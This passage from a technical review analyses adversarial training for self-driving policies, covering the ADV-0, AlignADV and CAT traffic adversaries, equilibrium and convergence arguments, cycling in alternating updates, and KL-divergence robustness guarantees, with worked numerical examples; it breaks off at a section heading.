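In the outer loop, the generator produces 32 futures for a new scene, and ADV-0 samples one with probability proportional to exp(−Ĵ/τ), where Ĵ is the estimated return. The other vehicle follows the sampled trajectory while the ego policy drives in the full simulator. ADV-0 adds the resulting drive to the cache, so the next round of scoring reflects the policy's current behavior. It then trains the ego policy on the actual rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning.

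This selection formula omits the prior's probabilities, which is correct if the 32 candidates are random draws, because likely futures then appear more often. However, the generator's settings include non-maximum suppression, a filter that discards near-duplicates. If the candidates passed through this filter, a common manoeuvre may appear only once and get no extra weight for being common.

Selection also adds to the shift towards harmful futures that fine-tuning has already produced. The preference loss uses a temperature of 0.05 and the selection step uses 0.1. If the generator had reached the Gibbs adversary at 0.05, selecting from a large number of its proposals at 0.1 would produce the Gibbs adversary at 1/(1/0.05 + 1/0.1), or about 0.033. The ego policy would therefore face a harsher adversary than the Gibbs adversary at either temperature alone.

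The adversary trains after every five updates of the ego policy, making five passes with batches of 32 scenes. PPO collects 4,096 steps of driving for each update, so with PPO the adversary trains about every 20,000 steps, or 49 times in a run of one million steps. PPO discards its data after each update, so it learns only from recent attacks. Nie and colleagues also use TD3 and SAC, two reinforcement learning algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, including drives against earlier versions of the adversary. They store only a fixed amount of recent driving, which limits how much they learn from outdated attacks. Nie and colleagues see some benefit in keeping older attacks, since a mixture of old and new attacks makes it harder to overfit to one of them.

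One experiment with TD3 tested whether the adversary needs to keep adapting. The crash rates are averages over five types of test traffic:

| Adversary during training | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| None, recorded traffic only | 34.4% |
| Original generator, attacks selected by estimated return | 31.4% |
| Generator fine-tuned once, against the initial ego policy | 37.8% |
| Generator fine-tuned throughout training | 25.5% |

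Fine-tuning the generator once was worse than not fine-tuning it, which suggests that attacks aimed at an untrained policy are of little use for training a better one. But continued fine-tuning helped TD3 the most. With the other five algorithms that Nie and colleagues tried, it lowered the crash rate by only 0.2 to 1.8 points compared with the original generator. It also lengthened a run from 4.5 to 5.9 hours.

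### Attacking the whole return

Many earlier adversaries aim only to cause collisions. For example, *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced closed-loop adversarial training, which turns recorded drives into dangerous ones and breaks the search for an attack into standard motion-prediction problems. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), CAT picks the candidate trajectory with the highest product of three probabilities: that the other vehicle would take it, that the ego policy would respond with a particular path, and that the two would collide.

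CAT responds to the ego policy because it uses the policy's latest behaviour to predict the collision. If the policy learns to avoid one candidate, CAT can choose another. But the network that proposes the candidates never changes, so CAT can't make a rare manoeuvre appear more often.

The adversary's target also affects which trajectory it picks. Suppose one trajectory leads to a crash after 45 metres of a 50-metre route, while another blocks a junction so that the ego policy stops after 10 metres and stays there. Counting only progress and penalties, the return is 35 for the crash and 10 for the blocked junction. An adversary that seeks collisions picks the crash, although the blockage lowers the ego policy's return more.

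The game against such an adversary is also not zero-sum. The ego policy is rewarded for progress and speed as well as for avoiding collisions, so its losses do not equal the adversary's gains, and the saddle-point argument gives no lower bound on its return. ADV-0 makes the game zero-sum by having the adversary minimise the same return that the ego policy maximises, although its proxy only approximates that return.

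Nie and colleagues compared the two targets in 400 trials, using 20 unseen scenes at each of four training stages in each of five runs. Each trial had 32 candidates to choose from, and the ego policy could react to the chosen one.

| Basis for choosing the attack | Average return | Crashes | Failures without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| Collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
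| Estimated return | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Return measured in simulation | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

Choosing by estimated return caused fewer crashes than choosing by collisions, but did more damage overall. The proxy can detect only overlaps, yet it also finds failures without a collision, probably because a vehicle blocking the road overlaps the cached drives early and so gets a very low estimated return. When the ego policy meets that vehicle in the simulator, it can brake in time, but it then stalls or leaves the road.

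### Choosing the temperature

An adversary that always selects the most harmful candidate can make training worse. Nie and colleagues varied the temperature in the selection step and found the best results at 0.1. Near zero, the adversary always picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, and the ego policy performed worse. They suggest that the attacks overwhelmed the policy early in training, before it had learned any general skill. At 5.0, the attacks were too mild to expose weaknesses consistently, and training resembled domain randomisation, which varies the environment at random.

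What these temperatures mean depends on the scale of the returns. The table gives the probability of selecting the more harmful of two candidates:

| Gap in estimated return | τ = 0.1 | τ = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 99.995% | 55% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 88% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

A collision lowers the return by at least 10 points. On that scale, a temperature of 0.1 would nearly always select the worst candidate, as a temperature near zero does, and 5.0 would still strongly favour harmful attacks. The reported behaviour fits much better if the returns span a range of about one, because selection at 5.0 is then nearly uniform, while 0.1 leaves some chance for attacks that are almost as bad as the worst. Nie and colleagues mention no rescaling of returns before this step. Anyone who reproduces the method would need to know the scale of the returns before using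 their value of 0.1 or converting it into a trust-region radius.

### Attacks the policy can learn from

Temperature makes the worst attacks less frequent, but it doesn't distinguish hard attacks from ones that no policy could avoid. Like an adversary without limits, an unavoidable attack defeats good and bad drivers alike, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Mei and colleagues argue that such attacks also teach a policy to drive too cautiously. Their system, AlignADV, tries to remove them and then concentrates training on scenes the current policy is likely to fail.

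AlignADV identifies hopeless attacks using a rule-based expert driver that is given every other vehicle's future path. An attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. AlignADV then fine-tunes DenseTNT with the same preference loss as ADV-0 but labels the pairs differently, preferring a solvable trajectory to an unsolvable one. If all 32 candidates for a scene are unsolvable, the preferred trajectory is the one in which the expert gets further. AlignADV fine-tunes DenseTNT only once, before the ego policy starts training. During training, it selects among the generator's candidates using CAT's collision formula.

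Before fine-tuning, 606 trajectories were unsolvable, about 4% of the total. This averages more than one per scene, and an adversary that picks the worst of 32 candidates could easily select one of them. Fine-tuning reduced the number to 20. The remaining attacks were about as dangerous as before, with the average minimum time to collision unchanged at 0.58 seconds.

Mei and colleagues define a scene as solvable if any policy could drive through it safely, but they test this with an expert that stays on its route and responds to threats only by braking or accelerating. An attack that a driver could escape only by swerving therefore counts as unsolvable, and the generator learns to avoid it.

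To choose scenes, AlignADV predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each one. The predictor uses the policy's actions in 149 standard situations and the actions it intends in states from earlier drives through the scene. AlignADV selects scenes with probability proportional to their predicted chance of failure, and updates the predictions every 25,000 steps. In the 10% of cases where the predictor was most confident of failure, the policy failed 88.5% of the time.

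Mei and colleagues trained policies with TD3 and tested them on 98 unseen scenes:

| Training method | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,000 |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen at random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 693,000 |
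| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,000 |

The full method needed 40.6% fewer steps than CAT to reach the 16% threshold. Most of the improvement in recorded traffic came from the choice of scenes. Removing unsolvable attacks lowered the crash rate by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs.

AlignADV learns faster, but it replaces the two-player contest with separate procedures for generating attacks and choosing scenes, and neither minimises the ego policy's return over a fixed set of distributions. The resulting policy therefore has no equilibrium floor, even if training converges. ADV-0 keeps the structure that could provide one, but it doesn't test for hopeless attacks. These produce some of the lowest returns, so its adversary learns to favour them as long as the generator can propose them.

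## Does training reach the equilibrium?

Nobody has shown that ADV-0 reaches an equilibrium. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that an idealised version of the game has exactly one value. The proof does not cover the alternating updates used in training, and the paper does not measure how far its trained policies are from equilibrium.

### The contraction proof

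The proof works with a value function, V(s), which gives the return the ego policy can expect from state s onward. An operator T takes any guess at V and produces a new guess by looking one step ahead:

(TV)(s) = max over a, min over Q of { E_Q[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ] + τ · D(Q‖P) }

Here s′ is the next state, which depends on the event y that the adversary draws from Q. Write X(y) for the quantity in square brackets. The Gibbs adversary solves the inner minimum, and substituting it leaves a "soft minimum":

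−τ · ln E_P[ exp(−X/τ) ]

The soft minimum is close to the lowest value of X when the temperature τ is low, and close to the average of X under the prior when τ is high. If X is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the soft minimum is 2.07 at τ = 0.1, 2.69 at τ = 1 and 4.96 at τ = 100.

If two versions of X differ by at most Δ for every event, their soft minima also differ by at most Δ. Adding Δ to every value of X multiplies each exponential by exp(−Δ/τ), which adds exactly Δ to the soft minimum. Raising only some of the values by Δ adds less. At τ = 1, for example, raising the 2 to 3 adds 0.996, and raising the 8 to 9 adds 0.002. The maximum over actions has the same property.

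X multiplies V by γ, so applying T to two guesses at V shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its original size. T is therefore a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one V for which TV = V. Applying T repeatedly converges to this V from any starting guess. At γ = 0.99, 459 applications reduce the initial error to at most 1% of its size.

Nie and colleagues go further and describe the fixed point as the value of a unique Nash equilibrium, but a unique value does not imply a unique policy. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, then always going left, always going right and every mixture of the two have the same value. The KL penalty makes the adversary's equilibrium distribution unique, but the ego policy has no such penalty. Having several equilibrium policies does little harm, because they all secure the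 same value.

### Which game does the proof solve?

The operator maximizes over single actions, and the adversary's distribution inside the braces can differ for each action, so the adversary responds to the action itself. In the brake-or-swerve game, at a temperature near zero, the operator gives 2, which is the floor for always braking.

In a later discussion of the proof, Nie and colleagues appeal to Sion's minimax theorem, which lets the maximum and minimum change places when the score is linear in one player's probabilities and convex in the other's. This condition holds if the ego policy chooses a mixture of actions and the adversary answers the whole mixture with one distribution. That game has a value of 4. But they then give the adversary's best response to a particular action, whereas a best response to the mixture would use the return averaged over its actions. The game is therefore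 again the one in which the adversary sees the action.

The KL penalty does not remove the discrepancy. If the prior makes the two events equally likely and τ = 1, the operator gives 2.69 and the game with mixed actions gives 4.06.

ADV-0's adversary commits to a trajectory without seeing the ego policy's next action, so the higher value applies. The pair that the operator yields, in which the ego policy brakes and the lead car stops, isn't an equilibrium of that game, because the ego policy would gain by swerving. The proof is easy to repair by taking the operator's maximum over mixtures of actions. The soft minimum then applies to the average over the mixture, and every step of the contraction argument still works.

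A difference in timing is harder to fix. At every time step, the operator lets the adversary draw a new event and penalizes its distance from the prior, whereas ADV-0's adversary chooses once per drive. During the drive, the ego policy can infer which trajectory the other vehicle is following, so its best action may depend on what it has already seen as well as on the current state. A value function of the current state alone can't represent this dependence on the past.

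### What the program leaves out

Nie and colleagues acknowledge several differences between the idealised game and their program, including that the ego policy's reward omits the KL term. If the adversary chooses once per drive, the omission doesn't change the ego policy's best reply, because the ego policy can't change the distance between a fixed Q and the prior. But the omission does matter in the game that the theorem describes, because the penalty there accumulates over the states visited, so the ego policy could gain by steering towards states where the adversary's penalty is larger.

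The program also replaces the space of all trajectories with 32 candidates from the current generator. An attack outside those 32 cannot affect that drive, however harmful. The ego policy therefore trains against a weaker opponent than the one in the theorem, and its return in training can overstate its worst-case return.

The last acknowledged difference is the proxy, which estimates returns from cached drives. Nie and colleagues argue that the proxy only needs to rank the returns correctly. A correct ranking is enough to label pairs, but the Gibbs adversary also depends on the size of the gaps between returns.

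To test the proxy, they simulated 12,800 candidate attacks against ego policies that could react, and compared the measured returns with three kinds of estimate:

| Estimate | Rank correlation with measured returns | Pairs in the right order | Finds the worst of 32 candidates | Average return above the worst candidate's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns recorded in the same or similar scenes | 0.64 | 73% | 44% | 4.4 |
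| Neural network trained to predict returns | 0.71 | 76% | 51% | 3.4 |
| ADV-0's proxy | 0.77 | 80% | 61% | 2.3 |

The third column counts only pairs whose measured returns differ by more than 5 points. Compared with random choice, the proxy's attacks lowered the average return about 85% as much as the most damaging of the 32 candidates did.

These errors had little effect on training. When Nie and colleagues labelled the pairs with simulated returns instead of estimates, the crash rate fell only from 24.0% to 23.7%. If ADV-0 stops well short of equilibrium, the proxy is probably not the main reason.

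### How alternating training can cycle

A larger difference is the order of the updates. The operator's maximum accounts for the adversary's reply to each action, whereas ADV-0's outer loop improves the ego policy against a frozen adversary. Nie and colleagues treat alternating between the two players' updates as a form of policy iteration and state that it converges if both updates are exact.

The brake-or-swerve game is a counterexample. Let each player in turn switch to its best reply:

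| Step | Ego policy | Adversary | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Brakes | Stops the lead car | 2 |
| Ego policy retrains | Swerves | Stops the lead car | 6 |
| Adversary retrains | Swerves | Side car cuts in | 0 |
| Ego policy retrains | Brakes | Side car cuts in | 8 |
| Adversary retrains | Brakes | Stops the lead car | 2 |

The last row repeats the first, so the players cycle forever. Every update is a best response to the current opponent, but the ego policy's worst case alternates between 2 and 0 and never reaches 4.

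A KL penalty on the adversary may not stop the cycle. Suppose the prior makes the two events equally likely and τ = 5. The Gibbs adversary then stops the lead car in 77% of drives against a braking policy and in 23% against a swerving one. Swerving is the better response whenever the lead car stops in more than two thirds of drives, so the ego policy still switches every time. The cycle ends only when τ is above 8.66, where the adversary is too weak to make swerving the better response.

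ADV-0 makes a limited number of updates to one player before switching to the other, so neither reaches a full best reply. Smaller steps may slow a cycle without ending it. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu and colleagues tested best replies and small gradient steps on rock-paper-scissors, with the players updating in turn or simultaneously. None of the four combinations brought exploitability close to zero.

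Nie and colleagues tested for instability by training for two million steps, twice the usual length. None of the five ADV-0 runs diverged, and the standard deviation of the return was 2.02, similar to 2.11 for CAT, whose generator never changes. These results are evidence against a collapse in training, but they don't rule out cycling, since the return in the table above cycles forever while staying between 0 and 8, with the same average in every cycle.

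### Earlier evidence of instability

Researchers knew about these difficulties before ADV-0. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied the stability and convergence of robust adversarial reinforcement learning in linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and costs are quadratic. Nie and colleagues cite this study when warning that zero-sum training is prone to instability.

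Instability can arise even in such a simple system. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and the controller halves this offset at every step. An adversary's score at each step is x² minus twice the square of its push. If it pushes the car outward by 0.6x each time, the new offset is 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, so the offset grows by 10% per step. The adversary scores x² − 0.72x² = 0.28x² at each step, so its total score has no upper limit.

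If the controller instead removes 90% of the offset x at each step, the adversary's total can't exceed about 1.02 times the square of the initial offset. To stop the offset from shrinking, the adversary would have to push by at least 0.9x, which subtracts 1.62x² from its total while the offset adds only x². Of the two controllers, only this stronger one gives training a finite worst case to learn from at the start. In ADV-0, returns stay finite because drives are short.

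### Why one adversary may not be enough

Vinitsky and colleagues found a different problem in 2020 when they trained simulated robots against one adversary each, repeated the training from different random starts, and swapped the adversaries between runs. The robots earned high returns against the adversary they had trained with but far lower returns against adversaries from other runs. All these adversaries obeyed the same limits, so the policies were far from equilibrium even though their returns looked good at the end of training.

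They illustrate the likely cause with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind can topple it. The equilibrium may require the adversary to use a strong north wind on some walks and a strong south wind on others. A standard adversary network can't produce that mixture because it outputs either one force or a random force spread around a single average, and random gusts largely cancel out over a walk.

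Their remedy was to train against a population of adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. If the robot specialises against one of them, another can learn to exploit the weakness. With three adversaries, the robots coped about equally well with adversaries from any run. Returns also rose on a one-legged robot, Hopper, in eight tests with altered friction:

| Number of adversaries | Average return on Hopper |
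|---|---|
| 0 | 472 |
| 1 | 913 |
| 3 | 1,598 |
| 5 | 1,565 |

The effect was smaller on two other robots. With five adversaries instead of one, returns rose from 5,664 to 6,406 on HalfCheetah and barely changed on the four-legged Ant. More adversaries did not always help on Hopper either, possibly because they shared a fixed amount of training data and each learned from less of it. Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a theory of why populations work. A population might approximate the mixture that an equilibrium requires, or just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong.

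The wind example applies less directly to ADV-0's adversary, a generator that outputs a distribution over whole trajectories. A single network can therefore make the lead car stop in some drives and the side car cut across in others. But the generator can still converge to a narrow set of attacks, and ADV-0 trains only one generator per run.

The ego policy has the same limitation as the wind adversary. PPO and SAC usually draw continuous actions from a distribution around one preferred action, which makes it hard to brake in half of the drives and swerve in the other half. TD3 learns a deterministic policy, so in the brake-or-swerve game it could not guarantee more than 2, however long it trained.

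### Letting the adversary learn faster

Cycling stops if the adversary adapts much faster than the ego policy. Liu and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In the first, the adversary finds a best response to the current ego policy, and the ego policy then takes one small step. In the second, both take gradient steps, but the adversary's are much larger.

The brake-or-swerve game shows why this helps. If the ego policy brakes less than half the time, the adversary's best reply is the cut-in, and the next step makes the ego policy brake more. If it brakes more than half the time, the adversary stops the lead car, and the next step makes the ego policy brake less. The probability of braking therefore moves towards one half and then zigzags around it. The ego policy's floor eventually stays above 3.6 with a step size of 0.01 and above 3.9 with a step size of 0.001, where the best possible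 value is 4.

Liu and colleagues prove that both versions work in general zero-sum Markov games, under certain conditions. With enough steps, the average exploitability of the ego policies produced during training comes within any chosen tolerance of the minimum. If the adversary finds full best replies, the number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. In the gradient version, the adversary's step size scales with the fourth power of the tolerance and the ego policy's with the eighth, so halving the tolerance divides the adversary's step size by 16 and the ego policy's by 256.

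The theorem applies to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. It also requires the starting states to adequately cover the states that matter later. The guarantee is for an average over training, so to rely on it, the designer would deploy a policy drawn at random from those produced during training. The last policy may be worse. No comparable guarantee is available for neural networks. Liu and colleagues cite Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), who showed that finding even a local equilibrium is computationally hard in general problems of this type.

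Their experiments still support the approach. In Kuhn poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, full best replies gave the fastest convergence and the lowest exploitability, and a fast enough gradient adversary did nearly as well. In simulated wrestling between neural networks, scores oscillated when both sides learned at the same rate and settled quickly when the adversary learned faster.

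ADV-0's schedule makes the ego policy learn faster than the generator. With PPO, each ego update makes 10 passes over 4,096 steps of driving in batches of 256, which is 160 gradient steps, so five updates take 800. The generator then trains for five passes over batches of 32 scenes, or about 10 gradient steps, judging by its settings. Step counts for different networks are not directly comparable, but nothing in this schedule keeps the generator close to a best response.

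The selection step partly compensates, because for every drive ADV-0 chooses among the 32 candidates using the ego policy's cached behaviour. This resembles a quick best reply within a small set. But the cache may be out of date. A run of one million steps contains about 11,000 full-length drives, or 28 for each of the 400 training scenes, so the five cached drives for a scene can span almost a fifth of the run. The ego policy may have changed considerably in that time.

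### Getting stuck at a poor policy

Training can also converge without reaching an equilibrium. Gradient methods stop at a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves its return, although a large change might. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) prove that, under smoothness assumptions, training against adversaries that distort the policy's observations approaches a stationary point of the worst-case return. Their bound on the average squared gradient has one term that shrinks with the square root of the number of updates and another that depends on how well the adversary solves its own problem. More training of the ego policy cannot remove the second term.

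In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the initial policies ended up at a stationary point with a low return. Li and colleagues attribute this to the strongest adversary, which sharply lowers the return of fragile policies that lie between one robust policy and another, so small steps can't get from one to the other.

They propose a method called BARPO, which uses a less damaging adversary. This adversary looks for the distortion that most changes the policy's action probabilities, instead of the one that most reduces its return. BARPO also mixes in some ordinary training. The table gives returns on four simulated robots, first without an attack and then under the worst of six attacks:

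| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary greatly improved the worst result, but reduced the return without an attack by 32% to 72%. BARPO did better on both measures. No training method can beat the worst-case return of an equilibrium policy, so training against the strongest adversary had stopped well short of equilibrium, unless the six attacks missed much worse weaknesses in the BARPO policies.

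ADV-0's adversary changes the traffic, not the ego policy's observations, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But its ego policy is also a neural network trained by gradient steps, and it could get stuck in the same way. A learning curve that has levelled off wouldn't show whether training had reached an equilibrium or a poor stationary point.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

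A designer can test a trained policy by freezing it and training new adversaries against it. The new adversaries should start from several initial networks and use the same trust region or temperature as the original adversary. The policy's lowest return against any of them is an optimistic estimate of its worst case.

When Liu and colleagues used this test on their wrestlers, policies trained with a faster adversary lost less often than policies from equal-rate training, self-play or fictitious play. In fictitious play, each player responds to its opponent's average past behaviour.

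Reporting the lowest return across attacks matters because no single attack is always the strongest. Li and colleagues tested six attacks, including two kinds of learned adversary. Against ordinary policies, one kind did the most damage on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the other on Walker2d and Ant. Weak attacks can make a policy look far more robust than it is. The ordinary Hopper policy scored 2,923 under random noise and 79 under the strongest learned attack.

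The designer can't tell from the worst case alone how much better another policy could do. To estimate this, the designer can also freeze the adversary and train new ego policies against it. Their best possible return is at least the value of the game, so subtracting the frozen ego policy's worst case from it gives an upper limit on that policy's exploitability. Suppose an ego policy brakes in 60% of drives and the adversary it trained with stops the lead car in 60%. The ego policy's worst case is 3.6, and the best reply to the adversary has a return of 4.4. The gap of 0.8 is an upper limit on the true exploitability, which is 0.4. In large games, both searches may miss the best reply, so the measured gap can be too small.

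Nie and colleagues did not run either test. The closest they came was simulating all 32 candidates for each scene. Those candidates came from the generator that had trained alongside the ego policy, so the test could not find weaknesses that appear only outside the kinds of scenarios that generator tends to produce. The main driving results also come from the checkpoint that performed best in validation, which need not be the least exploitable.

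The missing test appears feasible. Fine-tuning the generator throughout training added 1.4 hours to a run, so training ten new generators against one frozen policy, for the same length of time each, would take roughly 14 hours on the same hardware.

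## What does the equilibrium guarantee inside and outside the trust region?

At an equilibrium of the KL-penalised game, the ego policy is guaranteed a minimum return against any traffic no further from the prior in KL divergence than the equilibrium adversary. Beyond that distance, the guaranteed return falls by τ for each additional nat. There is no guarantee for traffic that includes an event with zero probability under the prior.

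### Deriving the guarantee

The penalised game scores each pair of strategies by J(π, Q) + τ · D(Q‖P). The ego policy tries to raise this score and the adversary tries to lower it. Write V\* for the score at equilibrium. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives the saddle-point inequality for this game, which in the notation used here is

J(π, Q\*) + τ · D(Q\*‖P) ≤ V\* ≤ J(π\*, Q) + τ · D(Q‖P)

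for every ego policy π and every distribution Q. Moving the penalty to the other side of the right-hand half gives

J(π\*, Q) ≥ V\* − τ · D(Q‖P)

The result holds for every Q, near or far, because the penalised game has no boundary. Nie and colleagues derive their generalisation bound by a different method.

V\* is hard to interpret on its own because it includes a penalty that no car ever earns. Since V\* = J(π\*, Q\*) + τ · D(Q\*‖P), the guarantee can also be written in terms of an actual return:

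J(π\*, Q) ≥ J(π\*, Q\*) + τ · [ D(Q\*‖P) − D(Q‖P) ]

Let r\* be D(Q\*‖P), the distance between the equilibrium adversary and the prior. If Q is no further from the prior than r\*, the bracket is zero or positive, and the ego policy earns at least what it earns against the equilibrium adversary. If Q is one nat further from the prior than r\*, the guaranteed return is τ lower than what the policy earns against the equilibrium adversary.

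No policy has a higher worst-case return than π\* over the ball of radius r\*. The equilibrium adversary lies in that ball, and the left-hand half of the inequality shows that no other ego policy gets a higher return against it. The pair (π\*, Q\*) is therefore also an equilibrium of the constrained game with radius r\*. A designer who fixes the temperature also gets a trust region, but learns its radius only after training.

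The brake-or-swerve game illustrates this. Suppose the prior makes the two events equally likely and τ = 1. At equilibrium, the ego policy brakes in 56% of drives and the adversary stops the lead car in two thirds of drives, which is a distance of 0.057 nats from the prior. The guaranteed return is 4.00 up to that distance. If the lead car always stops, the distance is 0.69 nats, the guaranteed return is 3.36 and the actual return is 3.77. The half-and-half policy would earn 4 both in that traffic and under the prior, where the equilibrium policy earns 4.12.

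### An example with three events

A fixed policy makes the numbers easier to follow. For a fixed policy, the adversary's best reply is the Gibbs adversary, and the lowest penalised score is the soft minimum, −τ ln E_P[exp(−J/τ)], which takes the place of V\*. Suppose, with invented returns and τ = 10, that drives come in three kinds:

| Kind of drive | Return | Share under the prior | Share under the Gibbs adversary |
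|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 90% | 29.6% |
| Cut-in | 20 | 9.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong-way vehicle | 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The policy averages 47.0 under the prior and 27.9 against the Gibbs adversary, which is 1.10 nats away. The soft minimum is 27.9 + 10 × 1.10, or 38.9. The guarantee is therefore 38.9 minus 10 for every nat, and it can be compared with the actual return in different kinds of traffic:

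| Traffic | Distance from the prior (nats) | Actual return | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 0 | 47.0 | 38.9 |
| 50% ordinary, 40% cut-ins, 10% wrong-way vehicles | 0.73 | 33.0 | 31.6 |
| The Gibbs adversary | 1.10 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Cut-ins only | 2.31 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| Wrong-way vehicles only | 6.91 | 0 | −30.2 |

The last row is valid but useless, because no drive in this example can return less than 0. The straight line drops below 0 at 3.89 nats, and beyond that point the guarantee is weaker than the lowest possible return.

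The gap between the last two columns has an exact formula. The identity that proved the Gibbs adversary optimal, with its terms rearranged, is

J(Q) = V\* − τ · D(Q‖P) + τ · D(Q‖Q\*)

so the guarantee understates the return by τ times the divergence of the actual traffic from the Gibbs adversary. It is exact only if the traffic changes in the way that hurts this particular policy most for its distance. Real traffic has no reason to change like that, and most shifts of 1 nat would do less harm than the Gibbs adversary does.

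Every policy, even an untrained one, has a guarantee of this form, with its own soft minimum as the starting point. An equilibrium policy has the highest starting point possible at the chosen temperature. At τ = 10, the soft minima of the brisk and cautious policies from the first example are 45.7 and 48.9, so the cautious policy has the better guarantee at every distance. At τ = 50 the order reverses, with 49.4 for the brisk policy and 48.9 for the cautious one.

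### The worst case as a curve

The straight line makes more sense next to the curve that it approximates. For a fixed policy, let w(r) be the lowest average return that any distribution within r nats of the prior can produce. Each temperature picks out one point on this curve:

| Temperature | Soft minimum | Distance of the Gibbs adversary (nats) | Lowest return at that distance | Guarantee with wrong-way vehicles only |
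|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.9 | 0.21 | 39.7 | −94.2 |
| 10 | 38.9 | 1.10 | 27.9 | −30.2 |
| 5 | 29.3 | 3.17 | 13.4 | −5.2 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 6.86 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.91 | 0 | 0 |

The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, and it must be convex. If we mix the worst distribution within 1 nat of the prior equally with the worst within 3 nats, the mixture's return is the average of the two returns. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture is at most 2 nats from the prior. The lowest return at 2 nats therefore can't be higher than the midpoint between the lowest returns at 1 and 3 nats.

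The guarantee at temperature τ is the line with slope −τ that is tangent to this curve at the Gibbs adversary's distance. The line lies below the curve everywhere else.

Convexity also rules out a sudden drop in return at the edge of a trust region. The curve can only get flatter as the radius grows, so doubling the radius at most doubles the loss. In the example, the lowest return at 1.10 nats is 19.1 below the average under the prior, so at 2.20 nats it is at most 38.1 below, which means a return of at least 8.8. The tangent gives a tighter lower bound of 16.9, and the true value is about 19. To use the doubling rule, a designer needs only the average return under the prior and the floor at one radius, not the temperature.

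QuantEcon's *Robustness*, an online lecture for economists, uses a similar picture. It considers the set of values a decision rule can produce at each level of entropy, which the lecture uses to measure distance from the reference model. A designer can choose a rule with a narrower set, but its values are lower at low entropy. The cautious policy likewise has a narrower set than the brisk one and lower values at low entropy.

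Lowering the temperature flattens the line without making the policy safer. At τ = 0.1, the guarantee in the example falls by only 0.1 points per nat, but it starts at 0.7. This matters for ADV-0, whose best selection temperature was 0.1. If returns span about 50 points, the guarantee at that temperature would be little more than the worst event's return. If the returns were divided by 50 first, 0.1 would correspond to τ = 5 in the example, where the soft minimum is 29.3 on the original scale.

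### A fixed radius instead of a penalty

The saddle-point inequality for a hard KL ball covers only distributions inside the ball. In *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024) make this their main objection to distributionally robust optimisation, the general method of maximising the worst average over a set of distributions. They write that the method gives no guarantee if the true distribution lies outside the set.

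For KL balls, the dual formula that Kim and Sreenath use supplies a guarantee outside as well. In that formula, each temperature contributes a straight line below the curve w, the soft minimum minus τδ, and the floor comes from whichever line is highest at δ. That line stays below the curve outside the ball too. If τ_δ is the temperature at which the maximum occurs, then for every distribution Q

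J(Q) ≥ w(δ) − τ_δ · [ D(Q‖P) − δ ]

In the mild traffic of the brake-or-swerve game, the policy that always brakes earns at least 6.2 within a radius of 0.154 nats. The maximising temperature is 4.44, so this floor falls by at most 4.44 for each additional nat. At 0.5 nats the policy therefore still earns at least 4.7, and its actual worst case is 5.0. Yan and colleagues are right that the 6.2 floor doesn't apply outside the ball, but a designer who keeps the temperature from the calculation can use it to bound the loss there.

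With a hard ball, the slope outside it depends on the policy, just as the radius does with a penalty. The slope can be large when the radius is small, because the curve is steepest near the prior. In the three-event example, the slope is 20 points per nat at a radius of 0.21 nats, twice the slope at 1.10 nats.

Kim and Sreenath expand the soft minimum for high temperatures as the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, followed by terms for skew and heavier tails. The prior in the example has a mean of 46.98 and a variance of 82.5. At τ = 100, the first two terms give 46.57, close to the true value of 46.53. At τ = 10, they give 42.9, while the true value is 38.9, because the rare bad drives now dominate. The loss rises steeply at first because, for a small ball, it grows in proportion to the square root of the radius. The first hundredth of a nat therefore adds far more loss than a hundredth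 added later.

Small errors in the temperature lower the floor inside the ball only slightly. Because the formula takes a maximum, any temperature other than the best one gives a lower guarantee that is still valid. Kim and Sreenath show that this reduction grows with the square of the error. In the three-event example with a radius of 1.10 nats, using 11 instead of 10 lowers the floor by 0.1, and using 12 lowers it by 0.4. This tolerance helps their method, which relies on a network's estimate of the temperature.

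### Events that the prior excludes

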